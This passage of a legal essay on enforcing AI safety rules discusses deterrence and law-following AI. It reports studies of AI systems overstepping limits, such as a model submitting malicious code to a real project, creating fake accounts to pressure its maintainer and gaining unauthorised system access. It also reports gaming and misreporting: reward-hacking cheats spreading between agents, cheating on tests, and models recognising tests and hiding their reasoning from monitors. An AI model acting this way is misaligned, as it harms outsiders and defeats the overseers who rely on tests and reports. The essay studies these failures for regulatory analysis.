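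### Tests that models can recognise

Better verification can show that a test took place and what the result was, but a true result may still be misleading. According to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, overseers can notice a problem by auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, or investigating after an incident.

Monitoring AI models is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports on the properties that let an overseer catch a misbehaving model, which AISI had been tracking in its pre-release tests. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. One common safeguard is to have another AI system read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), newer models increasingly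 solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. AISI found no other method that can yet fully replace this safeguard.

Audits before release face a different problem because models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the big closed developers scored best in its family. The study does not show how often models consider this unprompted, or whether they then behave differently.

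If models behave differently when tested, a good average score may mean little. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) give a simple proof in *The Evaluation Differential*, using two hypothetical models. One misbehaves in every situation that looks like ordinary use and never in one that looks like a test, while the other misbehaves half the time in both. If half the trials look like tests, the two models get the same average. In their worked example, the safety limit for some kind of scheming is 10 percent, and a model that schemes in 5 percent of tests appears to pass. If being tested lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent.

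The 20 points are hypothetical, and evidence on the size of the real effect is mixed. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, which found more covert misbehaviour when researchers suppressed a model's thoughts about its situation and less when they added thoughts about being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found that one open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was unsafe in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. But suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes, and the danger may just have been more obvious in the more artificial scenarios. In one case a model concluded that it was probably being tested and took the dangerous action anyway because the instructions were explicit.

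*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports other researchers' finding that a model's saying it is being tested has little effect on what it does. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess one model's alignment (whether its aims are the intended ones) because the model seemed to recognise the test. Models can spoil a capability test by cheating, too. AISI treats its count of such attempts as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

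It is well established that models can recognise tests, but much less certain how far this distorts the results. The difference between a distorted result and a dishonest one would matter a great deal to a court applying the testing rule. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised an emissions test, but if a model learns to recognise tests on its own, its developer may run the required tests, report the results exactly and still be wrong about the danger. The regulator would then have a false picture of the model even though no one had broken the rule.

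### How much detection is enough to deter

In the standard economic model of deterrence, a company obeys a rule if the expected penalty for breaking it, *p* × *F*, is greater than the gain, *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty if caught. The model assumes that every developer is like Holmes's "bad man", who cares only about consequences, so it describes the companies that most need restraining.

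Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion finds a dangerous ability in a new model, and reporting it truthfully would delay the launch and cost €90 million in profit. Under the 3 percent cap in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the fine for hiding it could reach €600 million. At that maximum, the chance of detection must be above 15 percent (90/600) to make hiding the ability unprofitable on average. Even the weak inspection regime described earlier, with a 20 percent chance of catching a cheat, would be enough.

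California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a developer that was certain to be caught would still gain about 89 million after paying the fine, ignoring the difference between euros and dollars. The fine could deter a breach only if the state could count more than 90 separate violations.

The European figure is optimistic because it assumes that detection always leads to the maximum fine. The Commission must also prove intent or negligence, and may then impose a smaller fine. If it had a 30 percent chance of discovering the lie and a 50 percent chance of then proving intent or negligence, the overall chance would be 15 percent, and the developer would break even at the maximum fine. If the Commission typically fined companies 0.5 percent of turnover, or €100 million here, the overall chance would have to exceed 90 percent to make lying unprofitable. Nobody knows how likely the AI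 Office's few dozen officials are to discover a false test report, but their chance seems far below 90 percent.

Besides imposing fines, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or order a recall, as Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September 2026, according to Cornelißen. If a withdrawal cost the developer in the example another €1.2 billion in sales, the total at stake would be €1.8 billion, and a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough.

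Lawsuits and lost customers matter most in California, where the fine is small. If they would cost the developer $200 million, a detection chance of about 45 percent would be enough to deter a breach, whereas the fine alone would not deter one even if detection were certain. Volkswagen's settlement over its American cars cost far more than its fines did. A company's reputation can also suffer on less proof, since a leaked email can drive away customers long before it could persuade a judge. But these costs arise only if somebody discovers the breach, so a larger penalty would make no difference if the chance of discovery were zero.

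### Duties that may never be checkable

For most of the duties in the table, "unverifiable" describes how hard a breach is to prove at a particular time. A lie that nobody can detect in 2026 may be easy to prove in 2030, if an engineer leaves the company or chips that sign test results come into use. A duty can also become harder to check over time. Baker and colleagues expect computing limits to become easier to break as chips improve and algorithms need fewer operations, and they think inspectors probably could not prevent violations of a fixed limit indefinitely. Monitoring is already getting harder. A law that works today may therefore need revision in a few years, whether its duties become easier or harder to check.

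A duty to ensure that a model has no dangerous tendency in any circumstances may never be checkable. Testers can try only a finite number of situations, and real users will produce others. Better tools for reading a model's internal activity might rule out particular hidden aims, but it is hard to see how they could rule out all of them.

A duty that depends on what a developer privately believed is also hard to check. Emails and witnesses often reveal such beliefs, but if one manager suspected that a test had missed something and never mentioned it, no inspector will find out. A ban on small-scale work is hard to check too, because it covers things like an extra test that a developer runs on a few machines and then deletes. Inspectors could detect this only by watching ordinary computers as closely as data centres, which most countries would probably not accept.

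A legislature can often replace an uncheckable duty with one that inspectors can check. It could require developers to run a specified test on chips that sign the result, keep the original records for ten years and give the regulator access on request. A breach of any of these requirements would be fairly easy to prove. But a developer could meet them all with a model that is dangerous in a way the test does not measure.

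## Rules addressed to AI systems themselves

One response to the limits of testing is to require the model itself to obey the law wherever people use it. This would be hard to enforce, because nobody can fine or imprison an AI system.

Under today's law this difficulty does not arise, because legislatures address their rules to people and organisations. The testing rule requires the developer to test the model. If the developer uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to run the tests and draft the report, and the report is false, the developer has broken the rule. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that even companies and governments carry out their duties through the people who act for them. Animals have no legal duties. A New York court said so of chimpanzees in 2014, and the old practice of putting animals on trial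 now seems baffling.

AI agents are also not "agents" in the legal sense of someone who can act on another's behalf with legal effect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, reports an apparent consensus on this under the common law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that, however lawyers classify these systems, their actions will either comply with the law or violate it.

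### Agents designed to obey the law

O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that the law impose duties directly on capable AI agents. They would make each agent a *legal actor*, meaning the law attributes the agent's actions to the agent itself and can judge whether they breach its duties. A legal person, such as a company, also has rights. Legal systems already protect young children, corpses and some rivers while demanding little or nothing of them, so in principle something could also have duties without rights. The only historical example of this that the four scholars found is enslaved people. They reject slavery as a model for anything, and concede that it may be hard to withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely.

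Their argument starts from what an agent can do. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Current models can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability.

They also argue that without such duties a company could escape a check on its conduct by replacing its staff with AI. An employee has no duty to follow an illegal order and is personally liable for carrying one out, but AI software has no such liability. The problem is worst in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

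Such rules would work through the design of the agents. Older proposals for law-abiding machines involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead want developers to give agents a general disposition to find out what the law requires and do it, even when their users tell them otherwise. They contrast such agents with *AI henchmen*, which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that serves the user and seems worth the risk. Like Holmes's bad man, a henchman would avoid breaches that are easy to trace. The two designs therefore differ most in case C, where no outsider can detect a false report, because a henchman would write the report and a law-following agent would refuse.

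People would still bear the penalties. Courts could fine people who build or use henchmen, or hold those people liable for the harm. In high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone who wanted to deploy an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. The proposal covers only some laws, mainly criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law on compensating people for wrongs). It leaves open whether an agent may sometimes take an action that might be illegal.

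### Objections to the proposal

Many legal duties depend on a state of mind, and critics doubt that software has one. SB 53, for example, excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it is unclear what good faith would mean for an agent that drafted the statement. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that courts already infer people's intentions from outward evidence. A court could treat an agent as knowing any information it had been given, read its written reasoning, or one day use tools that examine its internal activity. A legislature could also drop the mental element and forbid agents to make any false statement in business. This last option seems the most practical, since the goal is to prevent harm rather than decide whether software is guilty.

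Another worry is that companies will blame their agents. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that developers and users would also have a duty to ensure that the agent follows the law. This meets the objection in principle, but a company in court could still try to blame the agent, so a legislature would have to state clearly that the agent's breach does not excuse the company.

In the comments on *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early version of the idea from 2022, one critic asked why AI should be built to follow law in particular. The critic argued that an AI that follows human preferences will obey clearly good laws anyway, and that obeying other laws may do harm. The 2025 article answers that people in a democracy have at least chosen their laws through a legitimate process, whereas a company that builds in its own idea of good values has no such mandate. This argument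 is good for core criminal law but weaker for obscure regulations that hardly any voters have heard of.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the legal and technical sides of making AI follow the law. Spanish law already recognises certain entities without legal personality, which makes the idea of an AI system as a legal actor seem less strange. The engineering is harder, because developers cannot simply write obedience into a system that learns from data.

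### What would replace punishment and acceptance

For John Austin, a duty required exposure to harm, so a rule whose penalty could never reach an AI agent would be mere advice to it. Kelsen's theory accommodates such a rule more easily because it treats a rule as a direction to officials to apply a penalty. The officials would still be human, and the agent would only need to be able to keep or break the rule. For example, a legislature could require courts to order a particular measure when they find that an agent has broken into someone's computer.

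That measure could be a fine on the company that deployed the agent, but then it is hard to see what the agent's own duty adds. It could instead be directed at the agent itself. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion by the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White that authorities could disable an agent, ban it from paid work for a time or confiscate its assets. None of this requires the agent to fear anything. But a court can also order the destruction of a dangerous dog, and nobody concludes that the dog broke the law. The old animal trials would fit Kelsen's formula too, so the formula alone cannot show that AI agents are suitable bearers of duties. Their suitability would have to rest on the ability to understand a rule and act on it.

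Kelsen also thought that a rule nobody can break is not a rule. If designers managed to build an agent that could not act illegally, he would probably have said that it was under no "ought". Present agents are far from that point.

Hart required officials to accept the legal system's rules as common standards, but ordinary citizens could obey for any reason, including fear or habit. An AI agent's lack of conscience would therefore not make a rule addressed to it invalid. O'Keefe and colleagues set aside whether an AI can truly accept a rule and ask only that it *act* like someone who does. Such an agent would treat the rule as a reason for its conduct, even when nobody is watching. Hart also thought that obligations rest on social pressure. For an AI, the nearest substitute is probably retraining, in which a developer changes the model after a breach.

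Hart's requirement would matter much more if AI agents took over officials' work. Suppose a regulator used agents to read test reports and decide which developers to pursue, and those agents applied the testing rule only when it suited whoever instructed them. If most of a state's officials behaved like that, it would be doubtful that the state met Hart's condition for having a legal system. This supports the authors' view that law-following agents are needed most in government.

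### Whether present agents keep to rules

In July 2026 AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, such tests ran with access to the open internet and with some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

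Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI's full account that October. During long tasks, a model writes summaries of its earlier work and continues from them. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before the attack and added up to 16 statements to its summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, with about four statements added, it answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When allowed to continue, it attacked in every trial, even with all 16 added. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

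So an explicit prohibition usually stopped the model, but facts that made the attack wrong did not. This is discouraging for law-following AI, because most laws are general and leave people to apply them to the facts. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm.

Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by saying that the maintainer was simulated. In one line of reasoning, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured continuing. This weakens the suggestion that courts could learn an agent's intentions from its written reasoning, because here the reasoning would have supported a defence of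 honest mistake.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
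| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because the attack looked difficult. In Schauer's terms, it did what the rule required without obeying it. The reasons are only indicative, since runs often involved several of them. GPT-6 Astra is hard to judge because it stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it received were fabricated.

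Other tests have gone wrong too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' actions were more excusable than in AISI's test, because the testers had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. After finding the fourth case, the company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe. In October 2026 it reported further unintended actions by its models on real websites.

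### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, and an agent that follows a rule when working alone may break it in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and several tests to check its solution, including a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answer a test expected. Agents could comply by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by making their code pass it.

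Of the agents who worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, which an automatic check had marked "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. Vaid traced most of the increase to the teams' instructions, which alone included a promise to accept any code that passed the tests agents could see. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

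This resembles case B, with an automatic check in place of the official. Agents may have taken the check's acceptance as permission, or they may simply have learned from the file how to cheat, and both seem to matter. In one experiment, telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of the same cheat from 96 to 68 percent. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw one still cheated.

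Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each. Each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the cheating rate after three rounds from 30 percent to 12 percent. In smaller teams, warnings were much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent still cheated.

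The results do not apply to every model or task. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. On a second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### What laboratory conduct can show about a duty

Like the experiments on people, these measure efficacy and cannot settle whether a duty exists. Breaking a rule does not disprove a duty, since burglars are bound by the law against burglary. Nor does compliance prove one, since a lift that will not move when overloaded complies with its weight limit but has no duty to do so.

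Experiments bear on the premise that agents can understand a rule and adjust their conduct to it. When asked, Mythos 5 could recognise that an attack was wrong, and an explicit ban stopped it in 22 of 25 trials, so it had both abilities. It used them unreliably, which is a reason to train agents better or keep them away from important work, but only a weak reason to say no rule could apply to them. The rules in both studies were task instructions, not statutes, and agents might treat a criminal law differently.

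Good results are harder to interpret than bad ones. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of the simulated runs. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked less, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. The same uncertainty would affect any requirement to show that an agent follows the law before it is used.

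If a duty led the agent in case C to refuse to draft a false test report, the developer could retrain it, use a different model or have an employee write the false sentence. The refusal would protect the public only if the agent could also tell the regulator, or if the law required the developer to keep a record of the refusal for inspectors to read.
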